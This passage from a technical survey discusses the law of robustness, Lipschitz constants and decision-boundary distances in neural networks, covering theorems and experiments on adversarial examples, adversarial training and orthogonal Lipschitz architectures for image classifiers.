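A network with continuous weights can compute infinitely many functions, so Bubeck and Sellke place a fine grid over the weights and apply the argument to the N functions on the grid. For p bounded parameters, ln N is about p times a logarithm.

The law is nearly the best possible for general functions. Placing a smooth bump of height yᵢ at each training point gives a function whose L is constant, with n(d + 1) parameters for the points' coordinates and labels. With fewer parameters, one can first project the inputs onto p/n dimensions. This multiplies the distances between points by about √(p/(nd)), which makes the bumps steeper by a factor of about √(nd/p).

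A function built from bumps memorises the labels and is close to zero on almost all new inputs. Isoperimetry makes something like this unavoidable, because a function whose Lipschitz constant L stays fixed as the dimension d grows varies by only about 1/√d over most of the data. A network can therefore be as smooth as the law allows and still learn nothing, which is reasonable when the labels are pure noise.

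The law still applies to a large network after pruning. If only s of the p weights are non-zero, s ln p replaces p in the bound. For networks with D layers, the bound becomes √(nd/(Dp)), but it barely depends on D if the product of the layers' spectral norms is at most polynomially large.

Bubeck and Sellke also made what they call a "highly speculative" comparison with real data. For MNIST, they guessed an effective dimension between 15 and 150, which puts nd between about one and ten million. In experiments by Madry and co-workers, the accuracy of adversarially trained MNIST networks under attack jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at around three million. For ImageNet, the same reasoning suggests 10 to 100 billion parameters, about a hundred times more than robustly trained networks had in 2021. These ranges are wide because the effective dimension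 is a guess, and the experiments measured test accuracy under l-infinity attacks but did not measure L.

### Why the size of the weights matters

Bubeck and Sellke constructed a three-layer network with a single adjustable parameter that violates the law. The signs of the d coordinates divide the sphere into 2^d cells, which can be labeled 1 or −1 in 2^(2^d) ways. With narrow gaps between the cells, each labeling extends to a function on the whole sphere with L of order d^(3/2) or less. The parameter selects one of these functions. With up to 2^d/100 random training points, typically at least three quarters are alone in their cells, so some value of the parameter fits all of those. For p = 1 and 2^d/100 points, the law would require L to grow exponentially with d.

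The parameter can do this because it ranges up to 2^(2^d), so it holds about 2^d bits, enough to store a label for every cell. The network also needs a very unusual activation function. Bubeck and Sellke prove that such a function exists but cannot describe it explicitly. They leave open whether ReLU networks allow a similar construction.

The assumption about the size of the weights matters little on a computer. A 32-bit weight has at most 2^32 values, so the number N of functions that a fixed architecture with p weights can represent is at most 2^(32p), and ln N is at most about 22p. The argument for finite families then gives the law, with a somewhat smaller constant, however large the weights are.

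### Two-layer networks with arbitrary weights

The original conjecture puts no limit on the weights. Shmalo (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks with Arbitrary Weights*, proved it up to a logarithm for ReLU and every other continuous piecewise-linear activation. The data are either uniform on a sphere in at least three dimensions or Gaussian. With high probability, every two-layer ReLU network whose mean squared error is at most σ² − ε has

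L ≥ cε·√( n / ((m + 1)·ln(C(m + 1)nd/ε)) ),

where c and C are constants.

A grid over the weights does not work here, because it would have to be infinite. Huge weights can also produce a perfectly smooth function, as in

1,000,001·max(0, x) − 1,000,000·max(0, x) = max(0, x).

Shmalo therefore uses a grid over the functions that the networks compute. He first rewrites each neuron as α·max(0, u·x − t), where u has length 1. The neuron has a kink along the hyperplane u·x = t, where it switches on. He then merges neurons that have the same hyperplane and adds their coefficients. In the example above, the merged neuron has α = 1.

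The main step, which Shmalo calls rigidity, proves that a small L now forces every coefficient to be small. Pick a neuron and a point on its hyperplane that lies on no other neuron's hyperplane. Such a point exists because two different hyperplanes meet, if at all, in a set of lower dimension. Close to this point all the other neurons are linear, so they cannot cancel the kink. Along the direction u, the slope of the network is some number β on one side of the hyperplane and β + α on the other. Both slopes must lie between −L and L, so

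|α| ≤ 2L.

This bound also holds for two neurons with large weights and slightly different hyperplanes. For example, the function 10⁶·max(0, x) − 10⁶·max(0, x − 10⁻⁶) never exceeds 1, but its slope between the two kinks is a million.

Because every coefficient is bounded in terms of L, a finite grid covers all the functions to any required accuracy. The logarithm of the number of grid points is about md times a logarithmic factor, and the rest of the proof follows Bubeck and Sellke. Only distinct kinks count, so the number of kink hyperplanes can replace m in the bound, and adding redundant neurons does not weaken it.

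On a sphere, the corresponding bound is |α|√(1 − t²) ≤ 2L. It fails on a circle because each kink consists of only two points, and other neurons can have kinks at the same points. Such a bound also fails for a smooth activation g, since the two-neuron function (g(z + η) − g(z))/η stays smooth as η shrinks, although its coefficients grow like 1/η.

When Shmalo's paper appeared in July 2026, nobody had removed the logarithm in general. For other activations, Shmalo proves the conjecture for a single neuron when n is sufficiently large compared with d, and for two or three neurons under further conditions. With two or more neurons, the case where d is larger than about n/(m ln(nd)) remained open, as did the question of whether two-layer networks with far fewer than n neurons can be as smooth as the law allows.

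With 2n neurons they can, apart from the logarithm. Shmalo's example is

f(x) = Σ yᵢρ(xᵢ·x),

where ρ(z) is 0 up to z = 3/4 and then rises in a straight line to 1 at z = 1. Each term uses two ReLU neurons and is non-zero only near its own training point. If no two training points have an inner product above 1/8 in absolute value, these regions do not overlap, and L on the sphere is less than 5.

### An example with 50,000 points

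The table uses n = 50,000 random points of length 1 in d = 3,072 dimensions, matching the number and dimension of the CIFAR-10 training images, with random signs as labels. Fitting these labels takes at least about 16 neurons. The table sets all unspecified constants to 1, so it shows only orders of magnitude. Its last column is 1/√(n/m), the largest distance the Lipschitz inequality could guarantee for an output margin of 1 if the conjecture holds.

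| Neurons m | Parameters | Conjectured minimum of L | Minimum with Shmalo's logarithm | Largest guaranteed distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 61,000 | 50 | 10 | 0.02 |
| 500 | 1.5 million | 10 | 2 | 0.1 |
| 50,000 | 154 million | 1 | 0.2 | 1 |

The points are about 1.41 apart, so a boundary could be about 0.7 from all of them. A network with 500 neurons could fit every label, but under the conjecture its Lipschitz constant could guarantee only about a seventh of that distance. With 50,000 neurons, the conjecture no longer imposes a useful limit. With probability above 99%, these data satisfy the inner-product condition in Shmalo's construction, and some network with 100,000 neurons then fits all the labels with a Lipschitz constant below 5.

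### From smoothness to distance

The law limits only the distance that L can guarantee, not the distance itself, because the steep part of a function may be far from the data. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on a classifier's class stability S, the average distance from a random input, whether or not it is classified correctly, to the nearest input that the classifier assigns to the other class. Unlike L, S depends only on the predictions, so rescaling the network's output does not change it.

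The theorem covers a finite set of N classifiers, with p = ln N at least n. It assumes isoperimetry, an input space in one piece, and a true error rate of at least R* for every classifier in the set, where R* ≥ ε. If n is large enough, then with high probability every classifier with a training error of at most R* − ε has

S < max{ (3K/ε)·√(cp/(nd)), √((8c/d)·ln(6K/ε)) },

where K is a constant and c comes from the isoperimetry assumption. When p is close to n, both terms are of order 1/√d. A constant S requires p to be of order nd, as in the law for L.

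The proof replaces the classifier with its signed distance function, whose magnitude is the distance to the other class and whose sign is the sign of the prediction. This function never changes faster than its input, so its Lipschitz constant is at most 1. Its average size is S, and dividing it by S gives a function with average size 1 and a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/S, so 1/S takes the place of L in the law.

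The same function shows a limitation of the theorem. Isoperimetry implies that the signed distance varies by only about 1/√d over most inputs. If S is much larger than 1/√d, the signed distance has the same sign almost everywhere, so the classifier assigns nearly all new inputs to the same class. A mixture of clusters avoids this problem because each cluster can have its own class. Von Berg and colleagues note that their results extend to mixtures.

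The average distance to the boundary can also be large when many training points are close to it. In the example with 50,000 points, a classifier could predict +1 only within 0.01 of each training point labelled +1. It would fit every label, and a typical new input would be more than 1.3 from its boundary, but half of the training points would have an input margin of only 0.01.

For networks with continuous weights, von Berg and colleagues prove a similar law for the average of |f(x)| divided by L, which they call normalised co-stability. This quantity is at most S, so an upper limit on it does not limit S. The theorem for finite sets still applies to networks with 32-bit weights, where ln N is at most about 22 times the number of weights.

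Von Berg and colleagues trained fully connected networks with four or eight hidden layers and 128 to 2,048 neurons per layer on MNIST and CIFAR-10, along with convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. They kept networks with a training accuracy of at least 99% and estimated S by attacking each image with larger and larger perturbations until the prediction changed. S increased with width and then levelled off, roughly as test accuracy did. On MNIST, the same happened with step-function neurons, whose output jumps from 0 to 1.

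These results are consistent with the law but do not test it directly. The law sets a maximum for S at each size, and a trained network could be far below it. The attacks also give only an upper bound on S.

### A larger limit does not make a network smoother

Shmalo's own experiment shows that a network can fail to use the capacity that extra neurons add. The experiment trained two-layer networks on 192 random points in 24 dimensions, with a penalty that favours a small L.

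| Neurons | Largest slope found | √(n/m) |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 5.5 | 2.8 |
| 96 | 4.9 | 1.4 |
| 384 | 4.8 | 0.7 |

Using sixteen times as many neurons cut √(n/m) by a factor of four but reduced the measured slope by only 14%. Smoother networks of the same size may exist, because the penalty applied to an upper bound on L and training did not reach the true minimum.

Greater width does not keep the boundary far from the data in the limit of long training either. On the nearly orthogonal data that Vardi and colleagues studied, the network at every KKT point has a boundary close to the training points, whatever its width. The boundary's distance from the data depends on where training starts and when it stops. A network with random weights already has a boundary close to most inputs.

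### Untrained networks

A linear function shows why. Let f(x) = w·x, where x has length √d and the coordinates of w are independent normal random variables with mean 0 and variance 1/d. Then f(x) is a standard normal random variable, and w has length about 1. The distance from x to the boundary is |f(x)|/‖w‖, with a median of about 0.67. For d = 3,072, x has length about 55, so a perturbation of little more than 1% of that length is typically enough to reach the boundary.

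Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues proved in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* that the same happens in untrained two-layer networks with ReLU or smooth activations. The hidden weights are random as above, and each of the m output weights is randomly 1/√m or −1/√m. With high probability, the output and the norm of its gradient at a given input x are both of order 1. Moving x by a distance R much smaller than √d switches only a small fraction of the ReLU neurons on or off, at most about R·√(2·ln(d)/d), so the gradient hardly changes. A single step along the gradient, with a length of order ‖x‖/√d, therefore changes the prediction.

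The output and slope stay of order 1 at any width m, because the factor 1/√m cancels the effect of adding neurons. The theorem for ReLU requires the width to be more than a power of ln d and less than about e^(d^0.24). Bubeck and colleagues do not settle the case of exponentially wide networks, but they expect adversarial examples there too. They add that, for ReLU networks, the sum of the neurons' weight vectors, each multiplied by its output weight, gives a single adversarial direction for every input.

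In the other direction, Tseran and Montúfar (2021), in *On the Expected Complexity of Maxout Networks*, proved a lower bound on the expected distance to the boundary. A maxout neuron outputs the largest of several linear functions, and they report a corresponding result for ReLU. For two classes, the expected distance from a random input to the boundary is at least

c/(8GB),

where c is a positive constant, G bounds the typical slopes of the neurons' inputs, and B is the highest probability density of the biases.

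The boundary of a linear classifier w·x + b lies within ε of x only if b falls in an interval of length 2ε‖w‖, which happens with probability at most 2εGB on average. With ε = 1/(4GB), this probability is at most 1/2, so the expected distance from x to the boundary is at least ε/2 = 1/(8GB).

If slopes and biases are of order 1, this lower bound is a constant in units where the inputs have length √d. The upper bound of Bubeck and colleagues is also a constant in these units. The boundary of an untrained network is therefore typically at a distance of order 1 from an input, which is small compared with the input's length. The lower bound requires random biases, so it does not apply to networks that start with all biases at zero.

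### Networks that stay close to their starting weights

A very wide network can fit its training data while each neuron's weights change only a little, because many small changes add up. Researchers call this lazy training. Wang, Ullah and colleagues proved in *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* that networks trained this way remain vulnerable to small changes in their inputs, as they were at random initialization.

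The inputs have length 1, the hidden weights start as standard normal numbers, and the output weights are fixed at ±1/√m. The theorem covers every network in which each neuron's weight vector is within C₀/√m of its starting value, for a constant C₀. For any given input, a single gradient step with length on the order of 1/√d changes the predictions of all these networks, with high probability over the starting weights. No training method that keeps the weights in this region can avoid the problem, including adversarial training. For any data distribution on the sphere, an attack of about this size makes every such network wrong on at least 90% of inputs.

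Training within this region changes too little to help. The m neurons each move by at most C₀/√m and have output weights of size 1/√m, so together they change the output by at most

m · (1/√m) · (C₀/√m) = C₀.

The output therefore stays of order 1, while the initial slope is of order √d. The weight changes can switch only about √m of the m neurons on or off at the input, too few to remove a slope of that size.

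The theorem requires a width of at least d^2.4 and at most a constant times e^(d^0.24). If that constant is 1, no width meets both conditions until d reaches about three million. These limits probably come from the proof, since the same behaviour appeared in much smaller networks. Wang and colleagues trained networks with 1,000 to 100,000 neurons to distinguish MNIST 0s from 1s, using images reduced to between 25 and 784 pixels. All had test errors below 1%, and the smallest gradient step that changed the classification, relative to the length of the image vector, shrank roughly like 1/√d.

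They also trained on adversarial examples while keeping the weights close to their starting values. With 1,000 neurons, accuracy under attack fell to zero once perturbations were slightly larger than 5/√d, which is 0.18 for full-size images. When they let each neuron's weights move slightly more than about 25/√m, networks became completely robust to attacks of size 0.2 on the full-size images.

In these experiments, a network had to leave the neighbourhood of its starting weights to become robust. Extra width can hinder this, because a wider network can fit the same data while moving each neuron less. A smaller starting slope would also weaken the argument, much as smaller starting weights helped in Melamed and colleagues' experiments.

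### Early stopping and overfitting

As the width of a lazily trained network tends to infinity, training becomes equivalent to regression with a fixed function called the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which determines how much fitting one input changes the output at another. Hou, Peng and Yang (2026) study this limit in *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks*. Their task is to predict a number, f*(x) plus Gaussian noise, from an input x in a cube of fixed dimension d. They measure the adversarial risk, which is the average over x of the largest squared difference between f*(x) and the prediction at any input within distance r of x.

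With gradient flow on the square loss, the result depends on when training stops. Let s be the number of derivatives that f* has, in a suitable sense, and assume that s is greater than d/2. If training stops at time n^((d+1)/(2s+d)), then in two or more dimensions the adversarial risk is at most a constant times

r² + n^(−2s/(2s+d)).

No method can guarantee a risk that is lower by more than a constant factor. Even f* can have a risk of order r², because its value changes between x and the perturbed input.

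If training continues until the network fits every noisy label, the risk is at least a constant times

ln(n·r^d),

provided that n·r^d is large. There are then about n·r^d training points within r of a typical input. The network reproduces the noise at each of them, and an attacker can move the input to the point with the largest error. The square of the largest of N Gaussian errors grows in proportion to ln N. Hou and colleagues prove that the same lower bound already holds at any time after n^(6/d + 1). For d = 5 and s = 3, the good stopping time is about n^0.55, and the lower bound applies after n^2.2.

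The network is equally wide in both cases, so the difference in robustness comes entirely from the length of training. This agrees with Bubeck and Sellke, who point out that their law only covers functions whose training error is below the noise level, so it doesn't apply if training stops at that level.

The risk grows without limit as n increases, but slowly, since squaring n·r^d only doubles the logarithm. The theorem also needs dense data. In ten dimensions with r = 0.1, n·r^d exceeds 1 only with more than ten billion training points. The growth also requires unbounded Gaussian noise. In classification, the closest equivalent to this noise is a wrong label, and Sanyal and colleagues prove a theorem about the damage wrong labels cause.

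In numerical tests on a noisy sine curve, a similar function in five dimensions and a medical dataset with ten variables, adversarial risk first fell and then rose as training continued. An actual ReLU network with 100,000 neurons, trained on ten noisy points, developed sharp spikes at those points. Hou and colleagues also prove that such spikes can ruin robustness even when they are harmless on average. For a kernel with an added narrow peak, the fully trained predictor becomes accurate on ordinary new inputs as n grows, but its adversarial risk diverges.

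Hou and colleagues' positive result does not contradict Wang and colleagues' finding that every lazily trained network is fragile, because the two settings differ. Hou and colleagues keep d fixed, so a perturbation of order ‖x‖/√d does not become small. They also start from two identical networks and subtract one output from the other, so the initial output and its slope are zero everywhere. This removes the random slope that Wang and colleagues' proof relies on.

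High-dimensional data can allow a smooth fit even with noisy labels, because the training points are far apart. Bombari and co-workers, cited by von Berg and colleagues, proved that enough parameters produce a smooth fit for regression in the kernel regime. The same work shows that this fails for a random features model, in which the hidden weights stay at their random starting values and only the output weights change. In low dimensions with dense data, no amount of width can make a network smooth if it fits every label, because two points 0.01 apart whose labels differ by 1 force a slope of at least 100 between them.

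## Measured distances, and training that enlarges them

For a network trained on real images, researchers can usually only bound an input's distance to the decision boundary, from above with attacks and from below with certificates. Robust accuracy at radius ε is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly under every perturbation of size up to ε. It lies between the certified accuracy and the accuracy under attack at that radius.

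A wide gap between the distance an attack finds and the distance a certificate guarantees may mean that the attack is weak, that the certificate is loose, or both. For ordinary networks the certificate is often the weaker of the two, because multiplying Lipschitz constants layer by layer makes the guaranteed distance much too small. For a network with a new defence, there is more reason to suspect the attack. Brau and colleagues note that many defences withstood the attacks known at the time and then failed against stronger or better-tuned ones.

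### The boundary during training

In *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020) tracked the average distance from images to the decision boundary during training. After each epoch, or pass through the training data, they ran the DeepFool attack on samples of 1,000 images. DeepFool replaces each class score with its linear approximation at the current input and moves to the nearest point where two of these approximations are equal. It repeats this until the prediction changes, and the length of the resulting perturbation is the estimated distance.

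Mickisch and colleagues' main example is a convolutional network trained on FASHION-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. Before training, the images lay very close to the boundary, as the theorems on random networks would suggest. The average distance jumped in the first epoch and then declined over the rest of the 40 epochs, in both the l2 and the l-infinity norm. It kept declining after the error rates had almost stopped changing. Training and test images were about equally far from the boundary. A fully connected network on MNIST showed a smaller decline. They also report the pattern for CIFAR-10 but don't show those results.

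The distances fell while the test error was still improving, so overfitting does not explain the decline well. Lack of capacity does not explain it either, since the same architecture kept larger distances under adversarial training, in which attacked images replaced half of each training batch. With this training, the average distance on FASHION-MNIST declined slightly but stayed fairly high. On MNIST it rose slightly, and the average l2 distance was nearly twice that of ordinary training. The benefit carried over to the l2 norm even though the attacks used in training were limited in l-infinity norm.

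The averages include misclassified images, which lie closer to the boundary than the others, but the correctly classified images also moved closer during ordinary training. Because all the distances are upper bounds, part of the decline could come from DeepFool working better on later networks. Checking this would require a second attack or a certificate.

### The minimum and the average

Lyu and Li's theorem concerns the smallest output margin after rescaling, so a falling average does not contradict it. In their experiment with handwritten 0s and 1s, Wu and Yu saw the minimum input margin rise while the average fell. They found the same on CIFAR-10 for logistic regression, a fully connected network and a convolutional network. Logistic regression cannot fit all of CIFAR-10, however, and Wu and Yu count a misclassified image's distance as negative, so the model's minimum may have risen only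 because the worst misclassified image moved closer to the decision boundary.

An attack of size ε succeeds on every input whose margin is below ε, so the whole distribution of margins matters, not only its lowest value. Suppose 999 images have a margin of 1 and one image has a margin of 0.01. Training then raises the smallest margin to 0.05 but halves the others to 0.5. An attack of size 0.04 used to succeed on one image and now succeeds on none. But an attack of size 0.7, which also used to succeed on only one image, now succeeds on all 1,000.

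If misclassified inputs count as having zero margin, the average margin equals the area under the curve of robust accuracy against ε. The minimum margin is only the ε at which this curve starts to fall.

This relation can be used to check published figures. Wu and Yu attacked an ordinary convolutional network on MNIST with perturbations of l2 size 2 and found that it still classified 87.5% of images correctly. If that were its true robust accuracy, the average margin would be at least 1.75, but their separate estimate, based on slopes sampled near each image, was 1.01. Accuracy under attack also barely fell between sizes 1 and 2, from 90.5% to 87.5%, which is typical when an attack no longer has useful gradients to follow. The attack probably missed many successful perturbations. The figures for a fully connected network are much more consistent, with 5.1% accuracy at size 2 and an estimated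 average margin of 0.80.

### Distance in different directions

The distance to the boundary depends strongly on the direction of the perturbation. For a linear classifier f(x) = w·x, the distance to the boundary within a subspace is |w·x| divided by the length of w's projection onto that subspace. Perturbations at right angles to w never reach the boundary. In D dimensions, the projection of w onto a random K-dimensional subspace is about √(K/D) times as long as w, so the distance within that subspace is about √(D/K) times the shortest distance in any direction. For a single random direction in a CIFAR-10 image this factor is about 55, which helps explain why random noise is much less harmful than an attack.

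Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, measured such distances in trained networks by restricting DeepFool to chosen subspaces. Their first test used 100-dimensional data in which the classes differed along only one direction and the other 99 contained noise. They trained a network with ten hidden layers of 500 neurons each and measured the following l2 distances.

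| Perturbations allowed | Median distance to the boundary |
|---|---|
| Along the direction that separates the classes | 2.5 |
| Anywhere at right angles to it | 12.4 |
| In a random three-dimensional subspace | 27.9 |
| In a random three-dimensional subspace at right angles to it | 102 |

For images, they divided the input space by spatial frequency, where low frequencies carry broad shapes and high frequencies carry fine patterns. In a MNIST network and in ResNet-50, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, the boundary was close to the data along low frequencies and much farther away along high ones. For a CIFAR-10 network, the distances were more even across frequencies.

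The data determined this pattern more than the architecture did. When the researchers swapped the low and high frequencies in every image and retrained the networks, the pattern largely reversed for MNIST and ImageNet. After they removed the high frequencies from the CIFAR-10 training images, the boundary moved far away in those directions, while accuracy on ordinary test images fell by only about three percentage points. The boundary of these networks lies close to the data mainly in directions that help to distinguish the classes.

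The boundary has to come somewhat close to the data in those directions, because it must pass through the gap between the two classes. But training can also put the boundary in a small gap when a larger one is available. In another synthetic test, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues placed groups of points from the two classes alternately along one direction, 10 units apart. A boundary that passed between every pair of neighbouring groups could stay about 5 units from each point. They then shifted the two classes a small distance ε in opposite ways along a second direction, so that a flat boundary could also separate them.

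With ε below 0.2, the networks made almost no use of the shift and separated the classes by the alternating pattern. When ε reached about 0.5, they switched abruptly to the flat boundary, which can be at most about 0.5 from the points of both classes. Test accuracy was 100% in both cases. Training produced this simpler boundary even though the other could have been ten times as far from the data, which is direct evidence against the idea that ordinary training maximises the input margin.

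### How many directions are close

Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, looked for several short paths to the boundary from each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images. They used an attack to find the shortest l2 perturbation that changed the prediction, then the shortest one perpendicular to it, and continued until they had 50 mutually perpendicular directions. They compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with one trained on adversarial examples of l2 size up to 0.5. The table gives accuracy when every image moves a set distance along its first or tenth direction.

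| l2 distance moved | Ordinary, closest | Ordinary, tenth | Adversarially trained, closest | Adversarially trained, tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.3% | 95.3% | 90.8% | 90.8% |
| 0.1 | 51.4% | 83.8% | 86.3% | 90.8% |
| 0.25 | 1.9% | 10.5% | 79.9% | 90.8% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 65.4% | 87.2% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 36.3% | 73.6% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 2.7% | 17.3% |

The median distance is a little over 0.1 for the ordinary network and between 0.5 and 1 for the adversarially trained one. Adversarial training increased the median distance at least fourfold but lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 4.4 percentage points. All these distances are upper bounds, so the boundary may be closer.

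In the ordinary network, every image has at least ten perpendicular directions that reach the boundary within 0.5. If the boundary near an image were a single flat sheet, a direction perpendicular to the shortest path would run parallel to the boundary and never reach it. The boundary must therefore curve around the image or surround it in several pieces, unless the path the attack found was far from the shortest one. Paiton and colleagues also tried random combinations of the 50 directions. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly as they included more directions, so the close boundary points are not isolated.

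On MNIST, the close directions were fewer. Moving 2 units along the closest direction reduced an ordinary network's accuracy to 1.8%, but moving the same distance along the tenth-closest left it at 93.6%. For more than 95% of MNIST images, the search found fewer than 30 directions, partly because many pixels are already at the limit of the permitted range.

Adversarial training also made the boundary flatter. The training method affected distance and curvature far more than the architecture did, and a much larger network gave similar results. The CIFAR-10 comparison used only one trained network per combination of method and architecture, but repeated training runs on MNIST differed little.

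### Losses that target the distance

Ordinary losses depend only on a network's outputs. In 2018, Elsayed and co-workers proposed a loss based on an estimate of the distance itself. If one replaces the scores with their linear approximations at x, as DeepFool does at each step, the l2 distance to the boundary between the true class y and another class j is

dⱼ(x) = (f_y(x) − fⱼ(x)) / ‖∇f_y(x) − ∇fⱼ(x)‖,

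where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the input. One form of the large-margin loss is then

max over j ≠ y of max(0, γ − dⱼ(x)).

The loss falls to zero once every estimated distance is at least γ, the margin the user chooses. For l-infinity distances, the denominator of the estimate uses the l1 norm. The loss can also be applied to a hidden layer's representation.

This loss relies on dⱼ, which uses only the slope at x and so doesn't guarantee any distance, as the steep network showed. Training could therefore reduce the loss by flattening the network around the training points without moving the boundary. Croce and co-workers addressed this with a penalty that also enlarges the region around each training point where a ReLU network is linear, since the estimate is exact inside that region.

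To raise the average margin, Wu and Yu's method treats all the layers before the last as a feature map and the last layer as a linear classifier, for which the distance to the decision boundary has a simple formula. One term in the loss increases this distance for correctly classified images, up to a cap that stops a few images from dominating. Another term keeps each weight matrix W close to orthogonal by penalising ‖WWᵀ − I‖², where I is the identity matrix. If the feature map has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, the distance in feature space is a lower bound on the distance in input space.

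For fully connected networks they report the following results. The attack has l2 size 2 on MNIST and 0.4 on CIFAR-10.

| Dataset | Training | Unaltered images | Under attack | Estimated average margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 98.2% | 5.1% | 0.80 |
| MNIST | Orthogonality penalty only | 96.0% | 34.1% | 1.36 |
| MNIST | Both terms | 96.0% | 38.4% | 1.41 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 54.0% | 10.0% | 0.17 |
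| CIFAR-10 | Orthogonality penalty only | 50.1% | 32.6% | 0.45 |
| CIFAR-10 | Both terms | 50.4% | 35.7% | 0.54 |

Most of the improvement came from limiting the Lipschitz constant, and the margin term added a little more. Neither term guarantees a minimum distance from the data to the decision boundary, because the penalty pushes the matrices toward orthogonality without enforcing it.

Max-margin adversarial training, which Ding and co-workers introduced in 2020, uses the boundary point x* nearest to a correctly classified input x with label y, instead of a linear approximation at x. If a small change to the weights raises y·f(x*) from zero to a, the boundary near x* moves away from x by about a/‖∇f(x*)‖. Lowering the loss at x* therefore increases the input margin of x. The method uses an attack to look for x* and lowers the loss there until the margin exceeds a chosen maximum. For misclassified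 inputs, it lowers the ordinary loss. The effective attack size adapts to each image, but the method still depends on an attack that finds points close to x*.

### Adversarial training

Ordinary adversarial training uses the same radius c for every input. It searches for the perturbation of size up to c that raises the loss most, then changes the weights to lower the loss at the perturbed input. The usual search method, projected gradient descent, takes repeated steps that increase the loss and returns the input to the permitted range after each one. The search can miss the worst perturbation, so the loss that training lowers may be smaller than the worst-case loss.

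For a linear classifier f(x) = w·x, no search is necessary. The worst l-infinity perturbation moves every coordinate by c against the sign of its weight, which lowers the output margin by c‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the l1 norm of w. The logistic loss of a training point becomes

ln(1 + exp(−y w·x + c‖w‖₁)).

This is equivalent to requiring the correct label everywhere in a box that extends c from the training point along each coordinate. If some linear classifier separates the boxes of the two classes, gradient descent converges to the direction of w that maximises

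(smallest value of y w·x over the training points − c‖w‖₁) / ‖w‖₂.

This is the l2 distance from the boundary to the nearest box. Every training point then has an l-infinity distance of more than c.

Li, Fang and co-workers proved this in 2020, but only for step sizes that are exponentially small in the square root of the dimension. Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, extended the result to every constant step size. The earlier example, with (3, 1) in class +1 and (−3, −1) in class −1, shows the effect of the radius.

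| Radius c | Direction of w | l2 distance | l-infinity distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | (3, 1) | 3.16 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | (5, 1) | 3.14 | 2.67 |
| 1 or more, but below 3 | (1, 0) | 3 | 3 |

Adversarial training trades some l2 distance for l-infinity distance, and in this example it reaches the largest possible l-infinity distance once c is at least 1. When c is above 3, no linear classifier can separate the boxes, and the theorem no longer applies.

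Convergence is slow. Feng and Paudice prove that the error in the direction of w shrinks at least as fast as ln ln t / ln t after t steps. This rate improves on the earlier bound of 1/√(ln t) but is still logarithmic, as in ordinary training. They also give a two-point dataset on which the error shrinks no faster and is still about 0.2 after a million steps.

They also show that no step size works quickly on all datasets. For any perturbation size c between 0 and 2 and any number of steps T above 64/c, they construct a single training point on which the adversarial loss still exceeds a constant depending only on c after T steps. One coordinate of the point is 2, and 16T⁴ others are tiny. The best classifier ignores the tiny coordinates, because perturbations of size c can reverse their signs. With large steps, the weights on these coordinates keep changing sign, and their sizes add up in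 the loss's c‖w‖₁ term. With small steps, the weight on the large coordinate grows too slowly. This worst case is far from ordinary data, since the point has 1.6 billion coordinates when T = 100.

The theorems cover only linear classifiers. In their experiments with neural networks, Feng and Paudice measured the curvature of the loss, not the distance to the boundary. The evidence about that distance in networks therefore comes from measurements such as those of Paiton and colleagues.

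Adversarial training can move the decision boundary away from the data even in directions where the training perturbations are small. On CIFAR-10, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found that these perturbations were mostly low-frequency, yet the boundary moved away most along high frequencies. The network had stopped using some of the fine patterns it used before. Its accuracy on unaltered images was 83%, compared with 93% after ordinary training.

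The effect can also be local to particular training images. The researchers replaced 100 CIFAR-10 training images with adversarial versions and trained an existing network a little longer. The boundary moved much farther from those 100 images in the direction of the original attack, but changed far less around 1,000 unaltered images. Robustness at some training points therefore did not spread fully to other inputs, which fits the concern about extending results from training points to the whole support.

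### Networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1

A network's layers can also be designed to limit its Lipschitz constant. If every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so does the whole network. The guaranteed l2 distance is then the output margin for two classes, or the score gap divided by √2 for more. Computing it takes a single run of the network.

This design removes the main flaw in the second premise. A training point can have an output margin of 2 only if the boundary is at least a distance of 2 away, so a loss that rewards large output margins has to push the boundary away from the training points.

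The certificate can still be smaller than the true distance where the output changes more slowly than the constant allows. For two classes, Brau and colleagues describe "signed distance classifiers", whose output near the boundary equals the signed distance to it. A smooth f has this property if its gradient has length 1 in a region containing the boundary. The two-neuron network from the first section is an example, since f(x) = x between −1 and 1.

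Orthogonal layers help keep the certificate tight. An orthogonal matrix preserves the length of every vector, so stacking such matrices avoids the loss that comes from multiplying larger spectral norms. Earlier methods kept matrices orthogonal through heavy computation, and most of the resulting networks had no more than 32 million parameters.

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, reduced this computation and trained networks with one to two billion parameters. Their method updates each orthogonal matrix by multiplying it by another orthogonal matrix close to the identity, so the product stays orthogonal. Because the second matrix is close to the identity, the first few terms of a power series approximate it well. Once per epoch, the method replaces every matrix with the nearest exactly orthogonal one to remove accumulated errors.

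LipNeXt also had to replace convolutions. The paper proves that a filter applied to one channel of an image, with edges that wrap around, preserves the distance between every pair of images only if it has a single non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter can only shift the image and perhaps reverse its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts some channels by one position in each direction and uses the orthogonal matrices to combine them.

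On ImageNet, LipNeXt improved certified accuracy at an l2 radius of 1 by up to 8% over earlier Lipschitz networks, and its performance kept improving with size. On CIFAR-10, it raised both certified accuracy and accuracy on unaltered images. The gains with size are consistent with the law of robustness, under which a smooth fit may need many parameters, but they are not a clean test of it because the architecture and training method also changed.

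### Certified accuracy from cluster structure

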